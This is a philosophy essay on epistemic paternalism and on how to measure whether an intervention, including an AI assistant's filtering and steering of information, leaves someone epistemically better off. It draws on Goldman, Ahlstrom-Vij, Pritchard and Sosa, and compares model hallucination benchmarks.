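# True belief, understanding and self-directed inquiry as measures of being epistemically better off

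## What does it mean to leave someone better off in what they believe and know?

Epistemic paternalism is the practice of interfering with someone's inquiry, without consulting them, for their own epistemic good. "Epistemic" means having to do with belief, evidence, knowledge and understanding. The philosopher Alvin Goldman named the practice in a 1991 article, and his best-known example came from the courtroom. An American judge may keep some relevant evidence from the jury, and the usual example is a defendant's earlier crimes. Jurors who hear about an old burglary may treat it as near-proof of the new one, so they may reach the right verdict more often if they never hear of it. *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (Pritchard, 2013) quotes at length a passage in which Goldman says such rules protect jurors from their own "folly", much as parents protect children by keeping dangerous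 toys from them.

Jurors can, at least in theory, form better beliefs from less evidence. In a formal model by Lester, Persico and Visschers (2008), processing evidence takes mental effort, so a judge who excludes one item can lead jurors to concentrate on a more informative one. The model shows that this effect is possible, but not that real exclusions usually work this way. Some legal scholars also reject the century-old view that evidence law promotes accuracy partly by acting paternalistically toward jurors. *Minimal Rationality and The Law of Evidence* (Allen, Pardo and colleagues, 2025) sets out to replace this view.

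Even on Goldman's reading, the jury is an awkward example of acting for someone's own good. Pritchard points out, as Goldman did, that the main beneficiaries are defendants. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, observes that a judge mostly wants the guilty convicted and the innocent freed. If false beliefs among jurors served that end better, the judge would probably stop protecting their true ones. A clearer case is a doctor who tells a patient about an illness although the patient has asked not to know. Bullock, in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, calls this kind of interference direct, because the person whose inquiry it disturbs is also the person it is meant to benefit.

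### The three conditions

Ahlstrom-Vij, whose 2013 book defends epistemic paternalism, gave the definition that most later writers start from. Epistemic paternalism means interfering with a person's freedom to inquire as they see fit (the interference condition), without consulting them about it (the non-consultation condition), in order to make them epistemically better off (the improvement condition).

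Jackson extends interference beyond Goldman's withheld evidence to include giving people evidence they did not want, changing how they weigh the evidence they have, and controlling the order in which they receive it. A teacher who praises simple theories and never mentions explanatory power will probably leave the class favouring the simpler theory, even without hiding any facts about the theories. Bullock's list also includes deception and coercion. Jackson would include only intentional and significant interference, since otherwise a neighbour who tells you more than you wanted to know might count as interfering.

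Ahlstrom-Vij's reason for not asking people first is that they are overconfident. They agree that others would benefit from advice on how to reason, but each tends to make an exception of themselves. In *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, Croce explains the non-consultation condition as the interferer acting regardless of what the person thinks, so it can be met even if the person would not have objected. Jackson finds this condition too weak, because someone could consult you, hear you refuse, and go ahead anyway. She prefers to speak of consent. In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Bernal and Axtell (2020) note that people who accept the role of juror willingly accept that the court will withhold some information. If that acceptance amounts to consent, then on Jackson's version the original example, Goldman's jury, may not be a case of paternalism.

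The improvement condition concerns the interferer's purpose, so a well-meant interference that fails to help still counts as paternalistic. Croce gives the example of a distracted professor who advises a young mathematician, Joseph, to work through a famous solved problem as if it were still open, so that he will fully understand its structure and solution. A week later she has forgotten her advice, finds him at work, and tells him the solution before he can speak. She means to help, but Joseph already knew the solution, so she gives him no new true belief about it and interrupts the exercise that was meant to give him understanding.

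Whether her purpose made sense depends on what "better off" means, which the three conditions don't define. Pritchard accordingly holds that nobody can evaluate epistemic paternalism without first having some conception of the relevant epistemic good. Without a definition of "better off", the improvement condition is nearly empty, because anyone who filters another person's information could satisfy it by naming whatever the filter happened to improve.

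On a definition of epistemic paternalism that Jackson draws from Goldman's work, the paternalist withholds evidence to make someone more likely to believe truths or avoid errors. Jackson objects that this assumes veritism, the view that truth is the only fundamental epistemic good (in the common version, having true beliefs and avoiding false ones). She substitutes the phrase "for their own epistemic good". A veritist can accept this wording, and so can someone who interferes to give another person better-justified beliefs or to turn their beliefs into knowledge. But the choice of measure then needs a separate argument, because two people can agree that an act is epistemic paternalism, agree on all its effects, and still disagree about whether it did the person any good.

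### What "better off" could refer to

True belief is the simplest candidate for a measure of being epistemically better off. Jackson mentions the person who reveals the ending of a film to someone who has asked not to hear it. The listener is annoyed but has gained a true belief, which veritists count as a gain, if a trivial one. Veritists can measure such gains by reliability, the share of the beliefs a method produces that are true, or by question-answering power, the number of a person's own questions that a method answers correctly. A method that answers very few questions, all of them correctly, does well on reliability but badly on question-answering power.

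Whether an intervention leaves someone epistemically better off also depends on how it affects beliefs other than the one it targets. Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, warns that evidence on one subject interacts with the rest of what a person knows, so correcting one belief can distort reasoning elsewhere. Joshi concludes that justified paternalism requires an exceptionally strong epistemic position, which few people ever have.

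A belief is justified when the person holds it on good grounds or formed it in a trustworthy way. Fratantonio's *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?* uses an example to distinguish justification from truth. Peter is so afraid of spiders that he always believes there are none around, even with webs in plain view. His friend Jane clears away the webs and then the spiders. Peter's belief is now true, and the evidence in front of him supports it. But he still holds it out of fear and would hold it just as firmly in a house full of spiders, so Jane has made his belief true without making it justified.

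Many philosophers think knowledge is the thing worth having, and on most accounts it requires a true belief and something further. Axtell's *Epistemic Value, Duty, and Virtue* opens with the standard illustration, which goes back to Plato. One guide knows the road to Larissa, while another has never been there and has only a correct opinion about which road to take, but both would get a traveller to the town.

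Fratantonio describes a similar case that involves an intervention. Jenny believes whatever she reads, whether in a novel or a history. Her parents remove all her books except the histories and one fantasy novel. She picks up a history at random and learns from it that the Second World War ended in 1945. Her belief is true and she has good evidence for it, but she could easily have picked up the fantasy and come to believe in unicorns, so many epistemologists would say she does not know the date. If her parents take away the fantasy too, it becomes plausible that she does know it, even though she is still careless about sources.

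Understanding is grasping why something is so, or how the parts of a subject fit together, well enough to explain and apply it. Bullock describes a teacher who presents Newtonian mechanics as a complete account of motion because students will then find quantum mechanics easier to learn. The students acquire a false belief, that the account is complete, as a step towards understanding a harder and more accurate theory. Someone who cares about understanding could approve of the lesson for that reason, while a veritist could approve only if the students later gain enough true beliefs to make up for the false one.

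The last candidate, epistemic agency, means directing one's own inquiry by choosing questions, gathering and weighing evidence, and drawing conclusions. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025), a paper on how language models deliver knowledge to users, takes a list of such tasks from the philosophy of inquiry. They include posing good questions, finding a strategy for answering them, recognising an answer when one has it, and judging when one has considered most of the relevant lines of investigation. In Croce's example, a geometry teacher holds back the tools for solving a problem so that the pupil can develop her own analytical skills. The pupil gets fewer correct answers that afternoon but does more of the work herself. The example is slightly uncomfortable because the teacher limits the pupil's choices to strengthen her ability to choose.

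For the philosopher Catherine Elgin, the source of a conclusion matters as well as its truth. *Althea* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fact-checking, applies her account to software. On this account, a system that hands over a verified conclusion, however accurate, replaces the user's agency instead of supporting it. Croce would add intellectual virtues, which are settled good habits of inquiry such as care with evidence. These are closely related to epistemic agency but distinct from it, since a careful person may not be given the chance to exercise that care.

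### Filtering and steering by an AI assistant

Judges, teachers and parents can influence what a few people at a time believe and know. AI assistants do something similar for a very large public, mainly by filtering and steering. Filtering is deciding which information reaches a person. Steering is using order, emphasis, framing or questions to influence what a person concludes or investigates.

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether vitamin D prevents colds. The assistant finds twelve trials but describes only ten. It leaves out two small, badly run trials with striking results because its developers trained it to omit findings that readers tend to overrate. This is filtering, and it closely resembles the judge's exclusion of an old conviction. Now suppose the assistant describes all twelve trials but puts the largest first, calls the small ones preliminary, and ends by asking whether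 the user has looked at who took part in them. This is steering, because the user will probably come away with a different view than if the striking results had come first.

Filtering is harder to notice in an assistant than in a list of search results. *Position* (2026), a paper about AI as an extension of the mind, notes that search engine users compared sources and judged their credibility themselves, whereas a generative model can search, filter, synthesize and explain in a single fluent answer. The paper warns that users may keep an illusion of understanding while losing the ability to check the answers they get.

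An assistant can steer someone without pushing them towards its own view. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, gives sample replies that return a decision to the user, such as "What matters most to you here?" This question steers users by turning their attention to their own values, but it leaves the conclusion to them.

Much of what an assistant does is not paternalism, because people ask for it. Someone who requests a one-paragraph summary, for example, has asked the assistant to leave things out. The vitamin D question is a borderline case, because the person wanted a short answer but did not ask the assistant to allow for their likely mistakes, and Jackson leaves open exactly what a person must consent to. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) raises a harder case, in which a user genuinely wants to explore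 the theory that the Earth is flat. That user may find added context about the evidence pedantic or irrelevant, but it may also keep them from adopting a false belief.

Whether or not a user asked for help, we still have to decide how to measure whether it left them better off. A person who asks a question and gets a correct answer gains a true belief, but may be no better at answering the next question of the same kind. One way to find out is to test their unassisted performance, meaning how well they judge or solve new problems once the assistant is taken away. Jenny would do badly on this test as soon as her parents put the novels back.

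Developers already say they aim for more than accuracy. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, around five values. One is honesty and transparency, and another is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An earlier version, which OpenAI introduced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, told models to avoid steering users with an agenda and to help them make their own best decisions. A truthful answer that leaves the user less inclined to think the matter through would serve honesty and transparency but arguably fail human agency.

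The philosophers' cases clearly show that the same intervention can help more by one measure than by another. Jane did Peter some good if the measure is true belief, but very little if it is justification. Those cases are small and somewhat contrived, however, and in ordinary use the measures might still rise and fall together, so that a developer who improved accuracy would improve the rest as well. *Althea* gives a reason to doubt this, since it treats accuracy, the encouragement of learning and the user's authorship of a conclusion as distinct dimensions of AI assistance. If the measures do diverge in practice, a high accuracy score alone cannot show that an assistant has left its users better off, and someone has to say which measure should be used to judge that.

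## How can being better off be measured by counting true beliefs?

Veritists can make the improvement condition definite by counting true and false beliefs, but it is hard to say which beliefs to count and how many true beliefs one false belief cancels. Ahlstrom-Vij, who defined epistemic paternalism by its three conditions, had already worked on this problem in his doctoral dissertation, written under the surname Ahlstrom.

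In *On Epistemic Agency*, Ahlstrom (2010) compares practices rather than single beliefs. A practice is a group's coordinated use of one or more methods. A method is a learned way of forming beliefs, such as looking things up in an encyclopaedia or asking an AI assistant, unlike eyesight, which is innate.

### From reliability to a person's own questions

The obvious first measure is reliability, which rises with true beliefs and falls with false ones. Used alone, it favours people who rarely commit to a belief. Ahlstrom therefore adds power, the number of true beliefs a method yields. Neither measure takes into account whether those beliefs matter to the person. An assistant that answered a question about back pain with thousands of accurate train times would score well on both.

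Ahlstrom therefore counts only true beliefs that answer questions the person wants answered. He calls this question-answering power, a measure he adapts from Goldman's 1986 book *Epistemology and Cognition*. Goldman measured the proportion of a person's questions that a method could answer, whereas Ahlstrom measures the number. Suppose a method answers 20 of your 40 questions, and you then become curious about 40 more that it cannot answer. The method's power falls by half on Goldman's measure, although it tells you exactly as much as before, but stays at 20 on Ahlstrom's.

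Only questions on the person's research agenda count. This agenda is the set of questions she considers most worthy of her limited time and attention. She need not have written them down, since an observer can often work them out from how she spends her effort. They count whether she asks them out of curiosity or because she needs the answers for something else.

An answer can be true and on topic but still useless, such as "something" in reply to a question about what caused a breakdown. Ahlstrom therefore counts only sufficiently informative answers. An answer qualifies if it is true and any normally functioning person who understood both it and the question, and took it to be true, would accept it as an answer. He admits that this may be more of a clarification than a definition, but it rules out gaining reliability through vagueness. Without it, an assistant could avoid almost all error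 by replying to every medical question with "several factors may be involved".

Counting also requires some way of telling one belief from two. For example, the belief that the sun is shining may or may not be the same as the belief that the sun is shining in New Brunswick on 14 September 2009. Ahlstrom doesn't try to settle this. He accepts the philosopher Andrew Latus's remark that talk of ratios and numbers has a "misleading air of precision", but replies that a comparison needs only rough judgements of more and less. Questions raise the same problem, because they can form a hierarchy from broad to narrow. A cancer researcher may ask what causes cancer, which mutated genes play a part, and which few of those genes matter most. Ahlstrom advises comparing two methods at the same level of the hierarchy. This works well when both methods face one fixed list of questions, since any arbitrariness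 in the list then affects them equally. It is less convincing in open-ended conversation, where one assistant may give a single broad answer and another a dozen narrow ones.

### When one practice outperforms another

Ahlstrom defines one practice as outperforming another for a given person if it does better on both reliability and question-answering power, or better on one and equally well on the other. The first practice can do better than the second, equally well or worse on each measure, so there are nine possible results.

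| Reliability of the first practice | Its question-answering power | Verdict on the first practice |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Better |
| Equal | Higher | Better |
| Higher | Equal | Better |
| Equal | Equal | Equally good |
| Higher | Lower | Incomparable |
| Lower | Higher | Incomparable |
| Equal | Lower | Worse |
| Lower | Equal | Worse |
| Lower | Lower | Worse |

A person might put the same 100 questions to two AI assistants and believe whatever they answer. Assistant A answers 90 of them, 81 correctly. Assistant B answers 60, 57 correctly. A gives the person more true beliefs, but 95% of B's answers are true, compared with 90% of A's. The two are incomparable because neither outperforms the other, and on Ahlstrom's view there is no epistemic reason to prefer either.

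There may well be a practical reason to prefer A or B. Someone checking whether two medicines are safe together would want B, since a mistake could be fatal. Someone collecting leads for a speculative project would probably want A and accept a few more false leads. Ahlstrom regards such reasons as legitimate but not epistemic.

The rule gives an odd result when an assistant answers very few questions. A third assistant that answers one of the hundred questions correctly and declines the rest has perfect reliability, so A, with its 81 truths, does not outperform it. Ahlstrom introduced power because a high ratio with hardly any truths seemed inadequate, yet his definition doesn't rank such a practice below A.

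A veritist who wants to rank A and B has to decide how many truths, *k*, each error cancels. A has 81 true beliefs and 9 false ones, so A scores 81 − 9*k*. B has 57 true beliefs and 3 false ones, so B scores 57 − 3*k*. A ranks higher if *k* is less than 4, B ranks higher if it is more, and they tie at 4. The aim of having true beliefs and avoiding false ones doesn't by itself determine *k*, which is a good reason for refusing to rank A and B on epistemic grounds alone.

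Ahlstrom avoids the hard cases of epistemic paternalism by requiring the paternalist to aim to make people more reliable without making them worse off in some other epistemic respect, such as question-answering power. Economists call a change that improves one thing and worsens nothing a Pareto improvement. Ahlstrom also assumes that people ask the same questions under the old practice and the new one.

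A filter that just withholds answers can meet this requirement only if every answer it removes is false. Suppose A's developers make it withhold its five lowest-confidence answers, four of which were wrong. It now answers 85 questions, 80 of them correctly, and its reliability rises from 90% to about 94%. But the user loses one correct answer, so the change does not meet the requirement.

In Goldman's jury example, jurors must return a verdict whether or not they hear about the old burglary, leaving hung juries aside. If keeping it from them raised the number of correct verdicts in a hundred from 80 to 85, both reliability and the number of true beliefs would go up. Withholding evidence can therefore satisfy Ahlstrom's requirement as long as people still answer the question, whereas withholding answers would usually fail it.

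### How often AI models guess

Real AI models also face a trade-off between giving true answers and avoiding errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes a benchmark of factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It measures accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, separately from what the firm calls the hallucination rate. This rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

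The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model doesn't get right that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. It is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are false. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, gets five wrong and declines the other five has a hallucination rate of 50%, although about 95% of its answers are true.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported in late October that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Google's earlier Gemini 4 Argon was 10 points less accurate but had a hallucination rate of only 4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had a rate of 50%.

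Artificial Analysis also combines right and wrong answers into a single index, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does neither for refusals. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero, so each wrong answer cancels one right answer. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly. Similar arithmetic gives the number of wrong answers and the reliability of all three models.

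| Model | Correct answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 96% |

Each model in the table has fewer truths but higher reliability than the one above it, so by Ahlstrom's definition no two of them are comparable. The index ranks Carbon first with 54, Claude second and Argon third with 46. Claude would come first if an error cancelled only half a truth, and Argon would come first if an error cancelled more than about four.

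A new model sometimes has both a lower hallucination rate and higher accuracy than the one before it. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51%, against 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and accuracy had risen by 4 points. This kind of change meets Ahlstrom's requirement, since errors fell without any loss of truths. But newer models do not always guess less. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports hallucination rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

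All these figures describe a model's answers, which may be quite different from what its users believe. A user who disbelieves a correct answer, or already knew it, gains no true belief from it, and a wrong guess does no harm to someone who ignores it. The benchmark also tests what a model can recall without searching, whereas many people use assistants that search the web. Finally, the firm chose the questions, and someone who asks about her family history or a local planning dispute could get a very different mix of truths and errors from the same model.

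### Degrees of belief

Counting true beliefs misses changes in confidence that don't change what a person believes. Goldman dealt with this in *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999) by scoring a person's degree of belief in the true answer on a scale from 0 to 1. On a yes-or-no question, someone certain of the true answer scores 1, someone undecided scores 0.5, and someone certain of the false answer scores 0.

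A user is 0.6 confident that a mushroom in her photograph is poisonous, which it is. An assistant points out a feature she had missed, and her confidence rises to 0.8. She held the true belief both before and after, so a simple count of true beliefs shows no gain, while Goldman's measure shows a gain of 0.2.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed another score in 1950, for judging weather forecasts. In its simplest form, the Brier score is the square of the difference between a person's degree of belief and the truth, where a true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. The mushroom picker's score falls from (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 to (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, an improvement of 0.12.

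On both measures the assistant helped her, but the measures differ in how they score unearned confidence. Suppose she holds ten beliefs, each with a confidence of 0.7, and seven of them are true, so her confidence matches her accuracy. A persuasive assistant then makes her certain of all ten without giving her any new evidence. Her average on Goldman's measure rises from 0.58 to 0.70, because she gains more on the seven true beliefs than she loses on the three false ones. Her average Brier score gets worse, rising from 0.21 to 0.30, because squaring gives extra weight to the large errors on the three false beliefs.

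The example generalizes. Anyone who is more than 0.5 confident of something can expect to score best on Goldman's measure by rounding up to certainty, whereas on the Brier score she can expect to do best by keeping her actual degree of belief. This difference matters for steering because an assistant can raise a user's confidence through tone and emphasis alone. A veritist who used Goldman's measure would have to approve of that whenever the user was already more likely right than wrong, which seems a strong reason to prefer the Brier score.

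Each measure also gives a single figure, so it will rank assistants that Ahlstrom leaves incomparable. A and B show how, if all 100 questions are yes-or-no and the user is certain of every answer she gets and undecided, at 0.5, wherever she gets none. Compared with being undecided, a true answer improves her score on Goldman's measure by 0.5 and a false one worsens it by 0.5, so one error cancels one truth. On the Brier score, a true answer improves her score by 0.25 and a false one worsens it by 0.75, so one error cancels three truths.

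Both rates are below four, so both measures favour A. But the logarithmic score, which shares the Brier score's advantage over Goldman's measure, treats certainty in a falsehood as infinitely bad, so it could not distinguish A from B, since each leaves the user certain of at least one falsehood. Using degrees of belief makes the measure finer, but the number of truths that an error cancels then depends on which score one picks.

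### Trivial truths

However a veritist counts true beliefs, one about the weather on some past Tuesday seems to count as much as one about a law of physics. Counting only answers to a person's own questions resolves just part of this trivial-truths objection. The philosopher Don Fallis raised the remaining part against Goldman in 2006, using a case that Ahlstrom adapts to his own account. One practice tells a person how to make the world a good and happy place, a question that interests her greatly. Another tells her when two television series, Hill Street Blues and Streets of San Francisco, are on. If she wants to know all three things, counting true beliefs ranks the second practice higher, because it gives her two and the first gives her one.

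Fallis's remedy is to weight each truth by how much it interests the person. If she cares ten times as much about the happy world as about either programme, the first practice wins ten to two. Goldman had resisted giving interest so large a role, for two reasons. One person's favourite questions may be easier than another's, so a high score need not show intellectual skill. And people often care intensely about a question because their money or life is at stake, which has little to do with epistemology.

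Ahlstrom points out that both worries apply equally to Goldman's own rule, which counts a question if the person has any interest in it. Someone may be interested only in easy questions, or interested in a question only because of the money. Ahlstrom doesn't object to weighting questions by interest, but he thinks his account doesn't need it. An agenda contains only the questions a person judges most worthy of pursuit, so he expects her to be similarly interested in each of them, and he expects few agendas to include questions about both world happiness and television times.

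That expectation suits a scientist choosing what to work on better than it suits an ordinary user of an AI assistant. Asking takes so little effort that the same person may ask about a biopsy result and a television schedule within a few minutes. She cares far more about some answers than others, but in an unweighted count, a dozen true beliefs about programme times would count for more than one true belief about the biopsy, so Fallis's weights seem necessary here.

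Appealing to a person's interests doesn't help when those interests are themselves banal. Ahlstrom considers a case, similar to one Richard Feldman had used against Goldman, in which someone must choose between two practices. The first would answer very few of her questions about the causes, treatment and prevention of cancer, and the second would answer a great many of her questions about the plots of soap operas. If both sets of questions are on her agenda, the second practice leaves her epistemically better off on his account. Weighting by interest would not change this if she cared equally about both. He accepts the same verdict even when the second practice instead tells her how to cause the greatest possible suffering.

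Ahlstrom replies that epistemic evaluation is specialised. The cancer research would be morally better and would probably give her a deeper sense of purpose, but neither is an epistemic advantage. He does allow epistemic reasons for changing one's questions. Tackling something difficult can improve the abilities a person needs for the questions she already has, and a new question may lead to a better way of answering an old one. Beyond that, he thinks epistemology offers little guidance on what anyone should want to know.

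He tests the reply against a rival account by the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout. They hold that a problem matters to the extent that a person has objective reasons to work on it, and trace these reasons back to human well-being. On their account, the soap operas would count as insignificant, but so would much of science and mathematics. Ahlstrom mentions the question of how many dimensions the universe has, which hardly seems insignificant even though answering it may never make anyone's life better.

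The appeal to specialisation is fairly persuasive when the questions are given and someone has to choose a method for answering them. An accurate rain gauge is still a good gauge when nobody needs to know about the rain. The appeal is less persuasive when the intervention changes the questions. If an assistant ended each reply about cancer by suggesting a lighter topic, its user might, after some months, be asking mostly about soap operas. Ahlstrom's account compares practices for people who are asking the same questions, so it doesn't cover a change of this kind. If we compared the counts anyway, the assistant would probably appear to have made the user better off, since it can answer questions about soap operas more often and more accurately than questions about cancer.

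### What a good inquirer would want to know

Pritchard is a veritist too, but he thinks the trivial-truths objection shows that counting true beliefs is a mistake. His paper *In Defence of Veritism* (2021) describes two doors. Behind one is a deep truth about the nature of the universe, and behind the other is the twelfth item on a café menu. Critics say that a veritist must be indifferent between the doors. Pritchard replies that a person who cares about truth would plainly choose the first door, and for that reason. He gives a similar reply to the objection that, if counting were all that mattered, we should give up serious inquiry, which may fail, and collect trivial truths instead. Nobody who loved the truth, he says, would do this.

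He lays much of the blame on Goldman, whom he describes as counting true beliefs and valuing them all equally. *Understanding and veritism* likewise calls for reclaiming the word "veritism" from Goldman. Ahlstrom's account qualifies this description somewhat, because it says Goldman's 1999 book confined evaluation to questions that interest the person. True beliefs about the menu would then count for nothing if the person had no interest in it, but they would still count as much as true beliefs about the universe for anyone interested in both.

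Pritchard (2019), in *Intellectual virtues and the epistemic value of truth*, argues that counting true beliefs is a mistake because it takes the single proposition as the unit of value. Any two true propositions are then worth the same, however much one of them reveals. Pritchard grants that a deep truth usually leads to many further truths, which might seem to justify counting, but sees no guarantee of this and thinks we should prefer the deep truth even when it leads to fewer. Valuing propositions by their complexity doesn't help either, since a long string of pointless claims is more complex than many laws of nature.

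Pritchard proposes instead that we find out what is epistemically good by asking what an intellectually virtuous inquirer would seek. Such a person has virtues such as being observant partly because she loves truth for its own sake. She would want "substantive cognitive contact with reality", which means beliefs that fit the world in important ways, rather than as many true beliefs as possible. A gambler who feels sure that her number will come up, and happens to be right, has a true belief but no such contact. Pritchard uses the same idea to respond to the swamping problem, which asks what justification could add to a belief that is already true.

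Sergei Levin shares Pritchard's sympathy for veritism but finds this proposal circular. In *Intellectually Virtuous Inquirer and the Practical Value of Truth*, Levin (2021) argues that it bases the greater value of deep truths on the virtuous inquirer's preference for them, even though that preference is part of what makes an inquirer virtuous. He also rejects the possible reply that this preference comes with the other virtues, because we can conceive of someone who has nearly every intellectual virtue and still maximises trivial truths.

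In his replies to critics (2021), Pritchard denies that he defines the virtuous inquirer by her preference for deep truths. He says we already understand independently what good inquirers seek, and that his opponents rely on this understanding too. The trivial-truths objection works only because the people who raise it expect a sensible inquirer to pick the deep truth.

This makes the definition non-circular, but it still explains little. The virtuous inquirer prefers to study the universe rather than the menu because doing so gives her more contact with reality. The account therefore depends on contact with reality, which Pritchard gives no way to measure. He concedes that his version is less precise than Goldman's, but he thinks counting beliefs only seems precise, because it is hard to say where one belief ends and another begins. Ahlstrom responded to that difficulty by settling for rough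 comparisons, and rough comparisons of contact with reality would not obviously be any worse.

Levin would explain the preference by the usefulness of deep truths, which tend to help people achieve their aims, if only indirectly. A sailor who knows that magic doesn't work won't buy a charm to calm the tides. Pritchard answers that a deep truth about the universe may have no practical use, while a trivial one may be very useful, and we would still want the deep one. He adds that Levin's proposal turns the epistemic good into a practical one. This seems right as far as it goes, since a hungry customer has every practical reason to choose the door with the menu behind it.

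Pritchard also needs a clearer independent idea of what the virtuous inquirer values than we have. Greco (2021), in *Pritchard's case for veritism*, appeals to the same inquirer but concludes that she plausibly values justified belief and knowledge for their own sake, which would make truth one epistemic good among several. Pritchard insists that she values knowledge because she values truth. They therefore disagree on the point that appealing to her was supposed to settle. Another critic asked whether Pritchard has replaced truth with a "rich grasp" of reality as the goal. Pritchard replies that this follows only if wanting the truth means wanting all truths equally, which he rejects.

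Pritchard's version of veritism also makes interference easier to justify than Ahlstrom's does. Ahlstrom's measure takes the person's questions as given, so nobody can claim to have made the soap-opera fan epistemically better off merely by turning her towards particle physics. Pritchard's version allows this claim, because a virtuous inquirer would presumably prefer the physics. An assistant's developer could then defend steering users away from what they asked and towards what a better inquirer would have asked, on the grounds that this serves their interest in truth.

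## Does it matter how a true belief was reached?

Suppose someone brainwashes a group of people into believing every sentence of an encyclopaedia that happens to contain no errors. This would score highly on both of Ahlstrom's measures, since all the new beliefs are true and many presumably answer questions these people had. The philosopher Ernest Sosa used a case like this, with the Encyclopaedia Britannica, in his comments on Pritchard's version of veritism. Pritchard quotes Sosa's verdict that the outcome would not be an "unalloyed good thing, not even epistemically".

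These people cannot explain why any of their new beliefs is true. They did nothing to find out, and they would have been just as sure of themselves if the encyclopaedia had been full of errors. Sosa's own explanation is that they lack competence. He treats a judgement as an attempt to reach the truth, as an archer's shot is an attempt to hit a target. A shot can be skilful and hit the target without hitting it because of the skill, as when one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back. A quiz contestant who guesses needs only the right answer, but an oncologist's judgement should be right because she is good at her job. Sosa calls this "truth through competence", which brainwashing doesn't provide.

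Pritchard agrees that something is missing but thinks a veritist can account for it. He imagines a variant in which someone gains knowledge of the whole encyclopaedia at a click of the fingers, which he says would be very desirable even if she understood little of it. In the brainwashing version, she wakes up with the beliefs but no idea where they came from. She is still better off than someone without them, but her position is unstable, and she ought to check the beliefs and work out why she holds them. Checking would give her further true beliefs, which could turn her original beliefs into knowledge.

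He also thinks Sosa is no longer a veritist if he treats competence as a basic epistemic good distinct from truth. Otherwise, competence must owe its value to its relation to truth, as veritists hold. But if competence is valuable only as a way of reaching the truth, it is hard to say what the brainwashed people are missing, because they already have the truth.

### Two identical cups of coffee

Philosophers call this difficulty the swamping problem, and they usually explain it with coffee. Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, describes two cups that are identical in taste, smell and every other respect. One came from a reliable machine, and the other came from an unreliable machine that happened to produce a good cup this time. A coffee lover has every reason to want the reliable machine, but no obvious reason to pay more for the cup that came from it. The argument about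 belief has the same structure:

1. If a property is valuable only as a means to some further good, and an item already has that good, the property adds no value to the item.
2. Every epistemic property of a belief, such as justification, is valuable only as a means to true belief.
3. Therefore, knowledge is no more valuable than a belief that is merely true.

Premise 1 is a general claim about value, and premise 2 is veritism. Critics first used the argument against reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is roughly true belief produced by a reliable method. But Pritchard points out that the argument applies equally to theories that take justification to be having good reasons, if those reasons matter only because they lead to truth.

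The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* attributes to J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis the objection that premise 1 proves too much. They argue that anyone who accepts it should also accept that a means to some good adds no value to something that fails to achieve that good. Justification would then never make a belief better, whether the belief was true or false. The objection is less damaging to veritists than it sounds, because they can reply that justification is useful while we don't know whether a belief is true, and an assistant's user is nearly always in that position. She has reason to want a well-supported answer even if the support turns out to have added nothing to an answer that was true anyway.

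Pritchard accepts the premises but thinks people have misread the conclusion. Premise 2 is only about epistemic value, so it follows only that knowledge is no more *epistemically* valuable than true belief, which veritists already believe. Knowledge may still be worth more in practical or ethical terms. In *No Virtuous Insulation*, Sjölin Wirling (2024) illustrates this reasoning with espionage. A good spying operation collects secrets without detection, but this leaves open whether spying is a good thing to do.

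She also argues that this separation conflicts with Pritchard's appeal to the virtuous inquirer. A virtuous person is supposed to love what deserves to be loved. If we judge the value of truth by the virtuous inquirer's love of it, then truth seems to be good without qualification, and a veritist can no longer treat epistemic value as a separate matter.

The diagnosis also has an awkward consequence for epistemic paternalism. Pritchard suggests that even a veritist has some reason to favour interventions that spread knowledge rather than mere true belief, if knowledge is more useful. But the improvement condition requires the interferer to aim at an epistemic benefit. If knowledge is better than true belief only in practical ways, someone who intervenes to turn a true belief into knowledge is acting for the person's practical good, which is ordinary paternalism.

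In his replies to critics, Pritchard adds that a person who knows something always has more true beliefs than someone who merely believes it truly. Sosa had objected that some basic knowledge, if there is any, does not rest on further beliefs. Pritchard answers that the extra beliefs must be present whether or not the knowledge rests on them. This gives veritists an epistemic reason to prefer knowledge, but only because extra truths come with it, so justification still adds nothing of its own.

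### What a reliable source adds

Goldman thought that a theory of knowledge would be in serious trouble if it implied that knowledge is worth no more than true belief. In 2009 he and Erik Olsson published two replies on behalf of reliabilism. Olsson prefers the reply that a true belief from a reliable source makes further true beliefs more likely. His *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (2009) bases this claim on four facts about ordinary life: similar questions tend to come up again, a method someone has used before is usually still available, people tend to reuse a method that gave them no trouble, and a reliable method tends to stay reliable.

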